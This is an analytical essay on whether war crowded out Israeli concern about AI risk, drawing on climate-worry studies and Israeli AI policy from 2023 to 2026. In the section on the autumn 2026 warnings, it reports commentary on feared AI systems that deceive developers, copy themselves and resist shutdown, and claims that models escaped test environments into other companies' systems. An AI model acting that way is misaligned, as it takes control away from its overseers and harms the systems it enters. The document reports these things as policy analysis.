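Norwegians became slightly less worried about climate change during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’ for climate change?*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) followed 7,998 people from January 2020, before the virus reached Norway, to January 2021. The fall was statistically significant but small. Among everyone who answered in each year, average worry went from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

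Something other than fear of infection probably caused this decline in climate worry, even though the decline on its own looks like displacement. Among the 2,065 participants who rated how worried they were about catching the virus and about a relative catching it, neither rating was related to how much their climate worry had changed. Norwegians born in 1980 or later feared the virus about as much as most older people did, but their climate worry did not fall significantly. However, Gregersen and colleagues measured fear of infection only once, and few people were very afraid for themselves, so the virus may have been too weak a threat to displace much climate worry. They also didn't ask about the pandemic's other burdens, such as lost income.

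*Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024), a larger European comparison, found that concern about the climate rose slightly across 28 countries between 2020 and 2021, and that people who feared COVID-19 more were also more worried about the climate.

Some disasters do seem to have pushed out other fears. Gregersen and colleagues cite research on Japan after the 2011 earthquake, when growing anxiety about nuclear accidents coincided with less anxiety about global warming and even about chemical additives in food. Changes in those other hazards would not easily explain this pattern. It also suggests that a violent shock might reduce other fears even though a drawn-out epidemic did not, which makes studies of war especially relevant.

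### Europeans and the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022, while the European Social Survey, a large academic poll, was conducting interviews. *The impact of Ukraine's war outbreak on green preferences in Europe* (D'Ecclesiis, Levi and Patriarca, 2025) compared people in nine countries who answered in the three months before the invasion with those who answered in the three months after. Worry about climate change was lower after the invasion by 10% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. People also felt less close to parties with strong environmental programmes, by a similar amount. Their sense of personal responsibility for the climate did not change significantly.

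This is the best evidence that war can displace a distant worry. The timing of the invasion was unrelated to climate politics, and climate worry had been rising in earlier years, so a long decline cannot explain the drop. Rising energy prices explained almost none of it. Public interest in the war, which D'Ecclesiis and colleagues measured by Google searches for "Ukraine", accounted for about a quarter of the drop, though the estimate is imprecise. Attention, as well as fear, may therefore have contributed.

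But different people answered before and after the invasion. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income and other traits, though the adjustment could have missed some differences between the two groups. They also had no comparable interviews after August 2022, so they could not tell whether the effect lasted.

The war in Ukraine may not have pushed out worry about climate change. Stefkovics (2025), in *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, compared surveys of the 27 European Union states from January 2022 and that autumn. Fear of climate change had risen in 19 countries, stayed the same in eight and fallen in none. Six of the nine countries that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues studied are in the Union, so worry in those six had apparently either recovered by autumn or never fallen, as measured by Stefkovics's question.

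The autumn survey followed an exceptionally hot and dry summer in Europe, which could have raised fear of climate change enough to conceal some displacement by the war. Stefkovics found a slightly smaller increase in worry about climate change in countries closer to the fighting, as a finite pool of worry would predict. The reported results give the number of countries but not the size of the changes, so it is hard to judge how much the war limited that worry.

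Grabbe (2025), at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, looked at a longer period, comparing a 2024 survey of nearly 8,000 people in five EU countries with answers from 2020. The pandemic and the invasion had made people considerably more concerned about their physical and economic security, but they still worried about climate change and wanted action on it.

The war seems to have lowered the priority of climate change. Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* reported a 2025 poll of 40,000 people in 50 countries, in which 52% put war among their three greatest concerns and 31% put climate change there. As in INSS's survey, the limit on choices makes this a poor measure of worry. But priority matters politically, since governments have to choose between problems even when voters worry about all of them.

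### Ukrainians under attack

*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) uses a survey of Ukrainians, who were living through the invasion that most Europeans experienced as news and higher bills. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology interviewed 2,014 of them by telephone in September and October 2023. The paper compares how much people said the war had changed their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, with how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change within three years.

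Just over half the respondents chose 10, meaning that their life had changed completely. According to the published counts, 56% of this group were rather or very worried about such weather, compared with 40% of people who chose 6 to 9 and 44% of those who chose 5 or less. After adjusting for age, sex and place of residence, Błaszczyk and Dyczek found that the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great in the worst-hit group as in the least affected. The share of worried people differed by 12 percentage points between these two groups, so the odds ratio does not mean that worry was more than twice as common.

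People whose lives the war had overturned worried most about the climate, which is the opposite of what we would expect if war used up people's capacity for worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that severe trauma destroys the assumption that the world is safe and so makes other disasters easier to imagine.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek had no data from before the war, so their study does not show that Ukrainians became more concerned about the climate after the invasion, although a Canadian climate communication group reported this in *Finding Hope in a Time of Crisis*. The people worst hit by the war might have been more worried about the climate all along, or concern might have fallen among Ukrainians as a whole but fallen least among the worst-hit.

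The result may also reflect how people answer surveys. Only people who gave the highest possible answer about the war differed clearly from the rest, and someone who readily chooses "10" may also readily choose "very worried". Respondents also may not have separated climate change from the war's environmental damage, which included the destruction of the Kakhovka dam a few months earlier.

In eastern Ukraine, however, much of which lies near the front, 40% of respondents were highly concerned about the climate, compared with about half in every other region. The lower figure could mean that fear of the war displaced concern about the climate where the fighting was worst. It could also reflect regional differences much older than the war, which is the kind of explanation Błaszczyk and Dyczek lean towards.

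### Climate worry in wartime Israel

In *Does Climate Change Worry Decrease during Armed Conflicts?*, Hamama-Raz and Shinan-Altman (2024) surveyed 402 Israeli adults from an internet panel in June 2022. They contacted the same people again in late March 2024, almost six months into the war in Gaza, and 202 responded. Among these 202, average worry about climate change had fallen from 2.50 to 2.24 on a five-point scale, and their assessment of its risks had fallen from 3.18 to 2.97. Everyday habits such as using public transport or covering a pan while cooking had not changed.

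The fall of 0.26 points is about 30% of a standard deviation, three times the drop in Europe after the invasion of Ukraine. It is the closest available parallel to the claim about AI because it is a decline in worry about a global threat, in Israel and in the same war.

The cause is less certain than the decline. Hamama-Raz and Shinan-Altman had no comparison group in a country at peace, and nearly two years passed between the surveys, so worry might have fallen even without the war. The season may also have mattered, because people in Israel answered the first survey at the start of the summer heat and the second in early spring.

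The study allows one check on this explanation. About a third of the participants had lost someone close to them or an acquaintance, knew someone who had been injured, were close to a hostage or had evacuated their homes. If war displaced worry about the climate, these people should have been less worried about it than the rest in 2024, but their experience of the war was not significantly related to their worry. The group had only 66 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference, and the war may also have frightened people who lost nobody. Still, the result resembles Norway's, where worry about the climate fell but not especially among those who feared the virus.

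The questionnaire also makes it hard to separate worry from attention, because its answers ran from "never" to "often" and so measured how frequently people worried. An Israeli who found climate change as frightening as ever, but thought about it less because of the war, would have scored lower. The recorded decline in worry could therefore be a decline in attention, like the one Sisco and colleagues found during the pandemic.

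Whatever effect the war had, many Israelis were still concerned about the environment after it began. In a Ben-Gurion University survey of 1,180 Israelis in late June 2024, 77% were concerned about growing air pollution, 76% about extreme events such as fires and heatwaves, and 51% about the sea flooding coastal cities. The university's report, *Broad public concern about climate change in Israel crosses political lines*, wrongly presented the 77% as the share concerned about climate change. In the university's *Climate Survey 2025*, 68% were worried about the climate crisis itself.

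The two surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure in 2025 does not mean that worry fell. Their results also cannot be compared with Hamama-Raz and Shinan-Altman's 2022 figures, which are average scores on a ten-item scale, not percentages of worried people. Wording makes a large difference in Israel. In 2024, right-wing voters were 17 points less concerned than left-wing voters about air pollution, while in JPPI's survey the two groups were 67 points apart on global warming as a danger to humanity.

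The 2025 survey allows a rough test of whether the burden of war explains who worries about the climate crisis. Only 39% of ultra-Orthodox Israelis were worried about it, compared with 75% of secular Israelis. Few ultra-Orthodox men serve in the army, while secular families supply many of its conscripts and reservists. If military service left people less worried about other threats, secular Israelis should be the less worried group. Religion and trust in science are likelier explanations. Three-quarters of secular respondents trusted scientists, compared with only a third of the ultra-Orthodox. Nearly half of the ultra-Orthodox said they felt indifferent to the crisis.

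None of these Israeli studies measured public attention separately. Yossi David, a communications researcher who worked on the 2024 survey, said Israelis knew a surprising amount about the climate "despite the lack of sufficient public discussion". If discussion was already limited before October 2023, the war cannot be the main reason for the lack. A proper test would count news reports, Knesset debates and climate bills in the years before and after the attack. It would also need to account for the judicial crisis of 2023.

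### Extinction headlines and AI's everyday harms

Critics of existential warnings about AI often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which limits selective reporting of convenient results.

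Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk, even after reading about catastrophe. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities, the participants came from the United States and Britain, and their concern about present problems stayed high even after the most dramatic warnings. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones.

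The experiments are further evidence against the idea that people have a small, fixed supply of worry. They do not test whether fear of war pushes out concern about AI in Israel, because both concerns in the experiments were about AI. Reading that AI might cause extinction may make someone more suspicious of AI in general, and so more alert to its biased decisions as well, whereas a rocket attack gives nobody a reason to be suspicious of AI.

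Hoes and Gilardi also studied displacement in the opposite direction, asking whether a remote danger could push out a near one, whereas war in Israel is a near danger that might push out a remote one. A family with a son in Gaza cannot put the war aside as easily as a reader can forget a headline. Even if their experiments showed no displacement at all, years of fighting might still displace fear of AI.

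### From climate change to AI

The difference between attention and worry probably applies in Israel too. During the pandemic, attention to the economy grew because the virus affected it, which suggests that Israelis at war should pay more attention to AI where it affects the fighting, in weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks. They should pay less attention to loss of control over AI, which has no obvious connection to Hamas or Hezbollah. A war could thus increase the total amount of talk about AI while reducing talk about existential risk.

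The studies allow a rough estimate of how much the displacement of worry might matter. Suppose that war had lowered Israelis' worry about AI by 10% of a standard deviation, as the invasion of Ukraine seems to have done to climate worry in Europe. If worry follows a bell curve, the 38% who called AI a serious danger in JPPI's survey would have been about 42% without the war. With the larger fall that Hamama-Raz and Shinan-Altman measured, it would have been about 50%. But 38% has not been enough to make the danger a political issue, and another four or 12 points probably would not have been either.

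The climate findings may also not apply to AI, because a less familiar worry may be easier to displace. By 2020 people had been hearing about climate change for decades, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, too well established for a new crisis to dislodge. Far fewer people had settled views on losing control of AI when war reached Israel in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

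Worry about existential AI risk may also never form. People cannot fear a danger they have not heard of, and war might keep warnings out of the news for so long that many Israelis never encounter them. The loss of attention would then eventually become a lack of worry, even though nobody had stopped worrying. The climate studies cannot rule this out, because nearly everyone in them already knew about climate change. Israelis' general worry about AI did rise as fast during the war as other people's, which counts against the idea that war blocked all warnings. But people can learn from daily use that AI invents facts or threatens their jobs, and they are unlikely to learn about loss of control that way.

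If war crowds out concern about AI by taking up people's attention, a survey should find that fewer people in Israel than in comparable countries at peace have heard the argument that AI could escape human control. Israelis who have heard it should be about as worried as people elsewhere who have. If Israelis knew the argument just as well but found it less frightening, a shortage of attention would not be the explanation.

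## Two waves of AI warnings in Israeli politics, in 2023 and 2026

Israeli politicians' actions on AI are easier to date than the public's feelings about it, because politicians speak and legislate on the record. They have had two waves of warnings to respond to, one in mid-2023, before the war, and one in September and October 2026, about five months after the ceasefire with Iran. If war kept AI risk out of Israeli politics, politicians should have begun to act on the first warnings, dropped the subject when the fighting started and returned to it when the fighting eased.

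### Altman's visit and a Knesset debate

Sam Altman visited Israel in early June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had recently testified to American lawmakers about the technology's dangers. Netanyahu spoke with him and with Elon Musk, and then promised Israelis a national policy on AI for both civilian and security purposes. He said he would convene think tanks within days to discuss it. According to Ynetnews' *Knesset discussing dangers of artificial intelligence*, he cited cybersecurity as his model, saying Israel had become a power in that field and would do the same in AI.

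Netanyahu promised strength. A national policy could also have covered the risks of AI, but he did not commit to covering them.

The first parliamentary response came from Orit Farkash-Hacohen, an opposition member and former innovation minister, who called a debate on the dangers and opportunities of AI in the Knesset's science and technology committee. It was the Knesset's first debate on the subject in years. She invited the Defence Ministry, the finance and economy ministries, the state's cyber and innovation agencies, Google, experts from Harvard and researchers from Israeli universities and institutes.

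Warnings that AI endangered humanity had prompted the debate, but the planned agenda, as Ynetnews reported it, covered the labour market, social cohesion, the stability of democratic institutions, and a growing dependence on machine decisions that could lead to discrimination and inequality. The committee also planned to ask how the Knesset could help Israeli industry take the lead. Loss of control was not among the dangers listed in advance, though someone may have raised it during the debate.

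### Netanyahu in California and at the United Nations

Netanyahu came much closer to the subject on 18 September, in his public conversation in California with Musk, Max Tegmark and Greg Brockman. *Israeli Prime Minister, Musk, Tegmark and Brockman discuss existential risk from AI*, a forum post written soon afterwards, quotes several of his remarks. He worried about companies that had become worth trillions almost overnight and were concentrating wealth and power in fewer and fewer hands. He asked how to bring "a measure of responsibility and ethics" into a technology that was changing exponentially.

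Netanyahu's views on extinction were less clear. Tegmark had written a book about what happens once machines surpass human intelligence, and Netanyahu said it led to the "existential question" of whether human or machine intelligence would spread into the cosmos. He called this a big philosophical question and added, "I'd like to think we have about six years for that." The post interprets this to mean that things would change drastically in about six years, but he may also have meant that the question could wait.

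He proposed a "robust discussion" with the other powers, based on their self-interest, and thought it offered a chance of "some degree of control over our future".

Four days later, on 22 September, the prime minister spoke more bluntly in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly, fifteen days before Hamas attacked. He listed dangers that included lost jobs, manipulated minds and wars driven by AI. He then said that an even greater threat might lie behind these, that self-taught machines could one day control humans instead of the other way round. He called on the leading nations to deal with the dangers quickly and together.

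This was the most likely political opening in Israel, but both September statements were in English and addressed mainly to foreigners. In June, Netanyahu had promised Israelis that their country would become an AI power. One commenter on the forum post, who wrote as an Israeli, had warned readers that Netanyahu's messages to foreign and domestic media often differed and that his words had little to do with his actions.

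The same commenter predicted that the government would not "move even a finger" on AI risk any time soon. The commenter said that the coalition was "solely focused" on the judicial overhaul, that it faced demands from its ultra-Orthodox parties, and that none of Netanyahu's governments had tried to deal with catastrophic risks. In this account, Netanyahu saw only Iran as an existential threat. The commenter is anonymous and plainly hostile to Netanyahu, but the reasons given for expecting inaction had nothing to do with a war in Gaza.

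### What became of the promises

The international discussion that Netanyahu had asked for took place within weeks, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Israel had just sent ground forces into Gaza, but it still took part and signed the summit's declaration, as did the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named unintended problems of control as one possible source.

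The declaration was not binding, so Israel gave up little by signing it. The summit also led to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Governments nominated the members of its advisory panel, and Israel's member was Ziv Katzir, the programme head who has called an AI apocalypse unlikely. Israel therefore remained part of the diplomatic discussion despite the war, although sending a representative is very different from having a prime minister who pursues the matter himself.

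Domestic policy work also continued. On 17 December 2023, ten weeks after the attack, the innovation and justice ministries published Israel's policy on AI regulation and ethics. The ministries advised against a general AI law. Each regulator was to deal with AI in its own field, in proportion to the risk, and to prefer soft tools such as standards and voluntary codes. The issues they discussed mostly concerned how particular products affect their users: discrimination, human oversight, explanation of decisions, disclosure that a customer is dealing with a machine, safety, liability and privacy.

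Farkash-Hacohen's ministry had published a draft of this document in late 2022, before the war and the warnings of 2023, when no one in government was yet talking about machines that control humans. The final version kept the draft's basic approach of light regulation, sector by sector. This rough comparison suggests that a year of warnings about extinction, including two from the prime minister, had little effect on the main civilian policy for AI. The ministries were able to finish the document during the war, which weakens the argument that the warnings would have changed it if the war had not intervened.

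The promised national policy took far longer. Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026) dates the government's approval to 16 June 2026, three years after Netanyahu had spoken of starting within days. The programme is meant to make Israel one of the world's leading countries in AI, much as he had said in 2023. By the time the government approved it, the Nagel Committee had advised on how to speed up development and the Prime Minister's Office had a National AI Directorate.

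The war surely caused some of the delay, but it cannot explain all of it. In *Israel's AI vision*, an analysis in the business newspaper Globes, Gilead (2026) counted the plan presented that August as the fourth of its kind and described a pattern of glittering appointments and little execution. Policies to promote AI were therefore slow too. Officials kept producing them, but none of these policies was mainly about the danger Netanyahu had described at the United Nations.

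### The warnings of autumn 2026

The second wave started with people inside AI companies. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building these systems were "gambling with our lives". He said they were racing towards an AI that could improve itself, even though some of them believed it could kill everyone. Within days, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in his essay *An Alien Mind* that AI systems would soon be smarter than people in important fields, including AI development.

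Israeli readers could follow all this in Hebrew and English. Israel Hayom published a long article on the fear of extinction on 10 September. A week later the Hebrew technology site People and Computers published Shwartz Altshuler's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice and the AI Race* (2026), which called Pachocki's essay an extraordinary event at the top of the industry. On 6 October the same site published Fialkov's *The Grave Warning in New York* (2026), about a hearing the day before at which all 51 members of New York's city council discussed existential risks from AI. Former employees of the leading companies testified there, alongside representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

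The most direct account of loss of control appeared in Zman Yisrael, the Hebrew sister site of The Times of Israel. *AI Doesn't Need to Think Like a Human to Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), a commentary published on 15 September, said senior people in the industry feared systems that would deceive their developers, copy themselves and stop anyone from switching them off, simply to complete their tasks.

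Other commentators doubted the warnings. On the same day, Kempinski (2026) interviewed Uzi Haddad, who heads the AI programme at the Jerusalem College of Technology, in *Israeli AI expert shatters scariest doomsday scenarios*. Haddad found the huge reaction to the researcher's post suspicious. He said companies that sell closed models were competing with a growing supply of open ones, which had let one large Israeli firm cut its costs by about 90%. Regulation, he said, could protect established companies from cheaper competitors as well as protecting the public. He attributed much of the fear to science fiction and worried more about people who treat AI as an oracle.

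Haddad's suspicion is reasonable, since companies can profit from rules that their rivals cannot afford to follow. But it applies less to Coxon, who had just quit his job at one of those companies. A company's motive for repeating a warning also doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

Hochman (2026), in *AI may not take over the world*, took the incidents behind the warnings more seriously. He wrote in Ynetnews that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and reached the real systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that models from Anthropic and Google had also got into outside systems during tests. He still thought a machine rebellion unlikely. He imagined people clicking "Accept" on every proposal from Solomon, an AI adviser with no desires. When officials ask it to halve road deaths, it proposes automatic speed limits, and when they ask it to reduce them to zero,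 it proposes a ban on driving. When asked to stop terrorism, it proposes collecting everyone's messages, locations and purchases, with a warning that respecting privacy would make the solution 40% less effective.

Hochman presents this as an alternative to losing control of AI, but part of it closely resembles what the warnings describe. Solomon does harm by competently pursuing a goal that its users stated badly. The difference is that the people in his story could still refuse. His terrorism example is the only place in these articles where Israel's security bears on the argument. A society that fears attacks has a strong reason to accept such a system's recommendations, so the conflict could make this kind of surrender more likely.

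A third response shared the alarm about AI but focused on different dangers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Forget robots*, the computer scientist Shmuel Itzkowitz called AI "a real danger to humanity", but mostly meant biased decisions about credit, jobs, welfare and court cases, along with fraud and false information. He still wanted governments to set enforceable rules and companies to put safety first even if it delayed their products. He also noted that OpenAI had just endorsed compulsory independent safety tests, and slowing or stopping development when safety could not be guaranteed.

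These sceptics cited films, commercial motives and more immediate harms, as sceptics do in countries at peace. None of them said that Israel had more urgent things to worry about. A handful of articles cannot show how many Israelis read about the warnings, or whether coverage was thinner than abroad. They do show that a war-weary press reported and debated the argument about loss of control in the middle of an election campaign.

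### AI in the election campaign

Politicians were already talking about AI when the warnings came. In mid-June the cabinet had approved the national programme, and a day later Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister who hoped to replace Netanyahu, announced an advisory committee on AI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Naftali Bennett forms AI committee to shape Israel's tech policy*, the committee was to make recommendations on innovation, education, regulation and security, with the aim of making Israel a regional and global leader. The members named were Yoav Shoham, a Stanford emeritus professor and co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs; Daniel Schreiber, who runs the insurer Lemonade; and Meir Feder, who heads Tel Aviv University's AI centre.

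The committee's brief was broad enough to include AI risk, since it covered regulation and Bennett's office said the committee would examine the challenges of AI as well as the opportunities. But the announcement did not mention loss of control, and the committee's stated purpose was to strengthen Israel's advantage in a field that had yet to reach its full potential.

Netanyahu went further and made AI a campaign theme. In August he reportedly promised the post of AI minister in the next government to Oren Dobronsky, an entrepreneur to whom he had given a reserved place on Likud's candidate list. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu promises high-tech entrepreneur Dobronsky AI minister role* describes a plan to present AI as a source of economic growth and a field in which Israel had to compete with the leading countries. Likud expected Dobronsky to work on AI in the economy, education,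 medicine and finance. The plan, as reported, did not include the threat that Netanyahu had described at the United Nations three years earlier.

Dobronsky caused a stir when reporters found a post in which he had called Donald Trump "a morally corrupt person" for leaving Israel out of negotiations with Iran. He apologised, then withdrew from the list because he would have had to give up his American citizenship. Azulay (2026), in *Netanyahu's pick Oren Dobronsky drops Likud Knesset bid*, reported on 8 September that he now meant to serve as a "professional AI minister" from outside the Knesset. Coxon's warning was spreading in the same week. Dobronsky was an obvious person to question about it, since the ruling party was offering him as an AI minister, but the coverage of him was about his post on Trump and his citizenship.

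The AI danger the Knesset did take up was forged campaign material. In late June, Gabay (2026) reported in *The Revolution That Will Change the Elections* that the Knesset's constitution committee had begun to discuss compulsory labels for deepfakes in election advertising. The acting director of the elections committee told members that anyone with a phone could make a picture of him voting for a particular party. At the end of August, Einhorn (2026) found in *No Budget for the Election Campaign?* that Likud and Eisenkot's party, Yashar, were the heaviest users of AI in that week's advertising. Two suspected AI-made videos had reached the elections committee and been taken down.

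Legislators could respond quickly to this problem because it threatened them directly, they could picture it, and a label was an obvious remedy. Loss of control has none of these features, which is one reason any parliament might neglect it, with or without a war.

Coverage of the party platforms also records no promise to test frontier AI or restrain its development, though reporters could have missed a line deep in a platform. In *Elections 2026*, published on 8 October, Konfortes (2026) examined what the platforms of the parties likely to enter the Knesset offered the technology industry. He wrote that the campaign was about the attack of 7 October, the conscription of ultra-Orthodox men, and whether Netanyahu should stay in office. Two days after the result, he called for the next government to make high-tech its top priority, whoever led it.

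### How much security dominated the vote

The usual explanation for this silence is that the election was about security, and JPPI's August 2026 survey seems to confirm it. In the survey, 31% of Israelis said security would be the most decisive issue for their vote, more than chose any other issue. The figure was 28% in July, but the difference could be due to chance.

But security fell well short of a majority. Relations between the government and the judiciary came next with 17%, followed by national unity with 15%, a more liberal state with 13%, the economy with 9% and a more Jewish state with 4%. The four answers about Israel's internal divisions and character add up to 49%. If other issues crowded AI out of the election, domestic politics did so more than security. The dispute over the courts also began before the war, and would probably have taken up much of the campaign even without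 it.

AI was not among the options, so anyone who meant to vote on it would have had to choose "none of these", which 8% did. That is a rough upper limit on the share of AI voters, and the true share must be far lower because the 8% includes everyone with some other unlisted concern. In May, 38% had called AI a serious danger to humanity. The gap between the two figures is what one would expect if people worry about AI when asked but do not vote on it.

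JPPI carried out the survey before Coxon resigned and before Pachocki's essay appeared, so it describes the electorate before these warnings and cannot show whether they changed anyone's priorities.

### After the election

The result gave politicians even less reason to take up a new subject, because neither camp had a majority and they spent November bargaining over a coalition. Avigdor Liberman's party signed first. The Straits Times' *Israel’s Eisenkot clinches first coalition agreement in bid to form government* (2026) reported that another party, the Democrats, had paused its talks because Eisenkot was also exploring a unity government. The Jerusalem Post's live election updates of 26 November reported that the Democrats had signed too, and that Liberman's party was to receive the defence and justice ministries.

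The reported terms of the agreements concern ministries and power, and they do not show whether the agreements include a clause on AI. If there is one, experience suggests that it would be about growth. During these weeks, the new Knesset had time to advance a bill that its majority considered urgent, which would limit how long a prime minister can serve.

On the evening of 6 December, Eisenkot told President Isaac Herzog that he had formed a government, which still needed Knesset approval. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026) called it an emergency government. It would depend on Arab parties, and Eisenkot promised new elections if he could not broaden it. That night, the father of a slain hostage announced a hunger strike outside Eisenkot's home in protest. The war was still influencing the debate over who could govern eight months after the ceasefire with Iran.

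### Did the war close an opening?

The argument that the war displaced concern about AI risk rests on Netanyahu. No other Israeli politician with comparable power had spoken of machines controlling humans, and he had done so while calling for international action. Two weeks later, he was leading a country at war. Leaders sometimes turn a passing interest into policy, as happened with Israel's cyber programme, which he liked to cite. Without the war, he might have had time to do the same with AI safety, and no later evidence can rule that out.

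He had started little, however. In the nearly four months between his promises of June 2023 and the attack, he announced no budget, office or bill to deal with loss of control, so there was no such project for the war to interrupt. The judicial crisis could explain this inactivity, which would mean that domestic politics had crowded out the issue. But from the start, his promises at home had been about becoming an AI power. The two efforts under way, international talks and the ministries' policy, both continued during the first ten weeks of fighting.

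By the autumn of 2026, the warnings were harder to dismiss than in 2023, because AI systems had broken out of tests and the companies themselves were asking for binding rules. Israel was no longer fighting Iran. Netanyahu had returned to AI, had a minister in waiting for it and had made it part of his campaign. If the war had merely suppressed a concern about loss of control, these were good conditions for it to return, but he talked about growth and competition. His main rivals did not raise the concern either.

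Someone who believes in crowding out could reply that 2026 was not a real pause. JPPI noted that war with Iran had at times seemed close to resuming that summer, and soldiers were still dying in Lebanon. Two of the three issues that Konfortes placed at the centre of the campaign, 7 October and conscription, were about the war. Political arguments about a war can continue for years after the fighting stops, so the lull may have freed less attention than the ceasefire date suggests.

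This reply explains why AI was not a leading issue, but not what politicians said about AI when they discussed it. Between June and September 2026 they approved a national programme, formed an advisory committee, promised a ministry and debated a labelling law. They had time for AI, and used it to address prosperity, national standing and the conduct of their own election.

The second wave also came at a bad time. The warnings spread in the week when parties filed their candidate lists, after most had settled on their campaign themes. The Knesset's summer sitting ordinarily ends in late July, so there was no regular committee schedule to fit a hearing into. In 2023, Altman arrived in early June, while the Knesset was sitting, and Farkash-Hacohen could call a debate for the following week. This timing may explain some of the difference between the two years.

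Some of the contrast with New York may also have causes other than war. New York's council could get the attention of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American companies, and question their representatives. Israeli politicians have no frontier developer of that size to regulate, and may see little point in hearings about systems built and controlled abroad. They would have the same reason not to act in peacetime. The lack of such a developer also makes catching up look more useful than restraint, since a government can at least fund efforts to catch up.

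## The national AI plan and control as sovereignty

Leadership in AI was already a security goal for Israel five years before the Hamas attack. In May 2018 the National Security Council, on Netanyahu's instructions, commissioned a plan to put Israel among the world's top five countries in key technologies, including AI. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the country's readiness, describes the plan's purpose as strengthening "scientific-technological resilience", a critical part of national security.

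Governments then did little to reach the top five. The audit found that no authorised government forum had discussed the finished plan. A committee under Orna Berry, a former chief scientist, produced a second plan, and the state approved about a fifth of the money the committee requested. Meanwhile, Israel fell from fifth place in 2019 to ninth in 2024 in a ranking by Tortoise Media, a British news company.

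| Plan | Recommended spending | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| National Initiative, 2018–2020 | NIS 10 billion | Never discussed it |
| Berry committee, 2020 | NIS 5 billion | Approved about NIS 1 billion |
| Nagel Committee, 2025 | NIS 25 billion | Adopted the main recommendations |
| National AI Directorate, 2026 | No itemised budget | Approved a programme in June 2026 |

By 2025, Israeli politicians usually talked about AI in terms of national decline. On 15 January, four days before the Gaza truce began, a Knesset subcommittee on AI discussed an urgent motion that Israel was losing ground to other countries in the field. The Knesset's *Protocol No. 9* (2025) lists Orit Farkash-Hacohen as the chair and one of the motion's sponsors. She had called the June 2023 debate on AI's dangers and opportunities and kept working on AI during the war, but the danger under discussion was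 now that Israel had too little AI.

### The Nagel Committee's proposals

Netanyahu convened the Nagel Committee in April 2025 to draw up the national AI plan. Its chair, Yaakov Nagel, is a reserve brigadier general who had just written a wartime defence plan for the prime minister. According to Technion Canada's *The Nagel Committee Report*, the committee for that earlier plan spent the autumn of 2024 planning Israel's security strategy and defence budget for the next decade.

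The new committee only had to design an AI body for the Prime Minister's Office, but the report it submitted on 4 August recommended spending NIS 25 billion (roughly $7 billion at the time) over five years. About NIS 18 billion of this would pay for a state-owned supercomputer with some 60,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models. Calcalist's *60,000 GPUs and global talent* lists other proposals, including a national language model, tax breaks for AI workers and investors, looser privacy laws and possibly a civilian nuclear reactor to supply the electricity. The committee wanted Israel to reach the top five in Tortoise's index.

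It justified all this by the country's survival. Leadership in AI, the committee wrote, is "not a strategic option but an existential necessity".

The argument starts from a long-standing security doctrine that a small country outnumbered by its enemies must make up for its size with better technology, intelligence and training, an advantage Israelis call the qualitative edge. The committee also predicted that the countries leading the AI race would determine the political and economic order of the near future. If both are true, a small country that falls behind in AI loses the advantage it needs to survive. "Existential" here refers to Israel's existence, which other countries' lead in AI would threaten. In warnings about existential AI risk, the danger comes from the technology itself and would remain even if Israel led the world.

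The doctrine is a weak argument for pursuing a top-five ranking. Israel needs an edge over its enemies, and it could overtake Canada in an index without gaining anything against Iran. The doctrine also doesn't require Israel to sacrifice safety for speed, because a country gains no edge from systems its own operators can't rely on. The committee could have used the same doctrine to argue for testing AI thoroughly.

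### The INSS critique

The fullest criticism came from Israel's security research community. Writing for INSS, Sobelman and Genkin (2025) argued in *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee* that the committee had pursued status symbols. Three of its seven strategic goals and two of its seven measurable targets concerned places in international rankings or the supercomputer. They also credited the committee with the first official admission that the existing national programme had failed.

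They then criticized how the rankings were calculated. Tortoise's index makes no allowance for a country's size, so Israel will keep slipping unless it spends disproportionately for the size of its economy. The index also counts LinkedIn profiles that mention AI skills and the popularity of projects on code-sharing sites, which are easy to manipulate. Israel rose sharply in two other indices in 2024, from Oxford Insights and Stanford University. Sobelman and Genkin traced that rise to both indices mistakenly counting the ministries' December 2023 paper on AI regulation and ethics as a formally adopted national policy. A government could therefore climb the rankings by publishing documents it never carried out, while useful work such as opening public databases would leave its position unchanged.

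Sobelman and Genkin objected to the supercomputer mainly on grounds of efficiency. Most of what the committee wanted AI to do for Israelis requires running existing models, which takes far less computing power than training new ones. Private companies, alone or with partners, have built nearly all the largest models, and governments buy slowly in a market that changes every few months. Sobelman and Genkin calculated that the machine would rank about 20th in the world in 2027, but that NIS 18 billion would not keep it there beyond 2028. The committee wanted all 60,000 processors in place by the end of 2029.

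They proposed spreading computing power across several sites. Universities would run their own centre and receive state-funded computing credits, the government would have a smaller facility for sensitive data, and American companies would build data centres in Israel with local partners.

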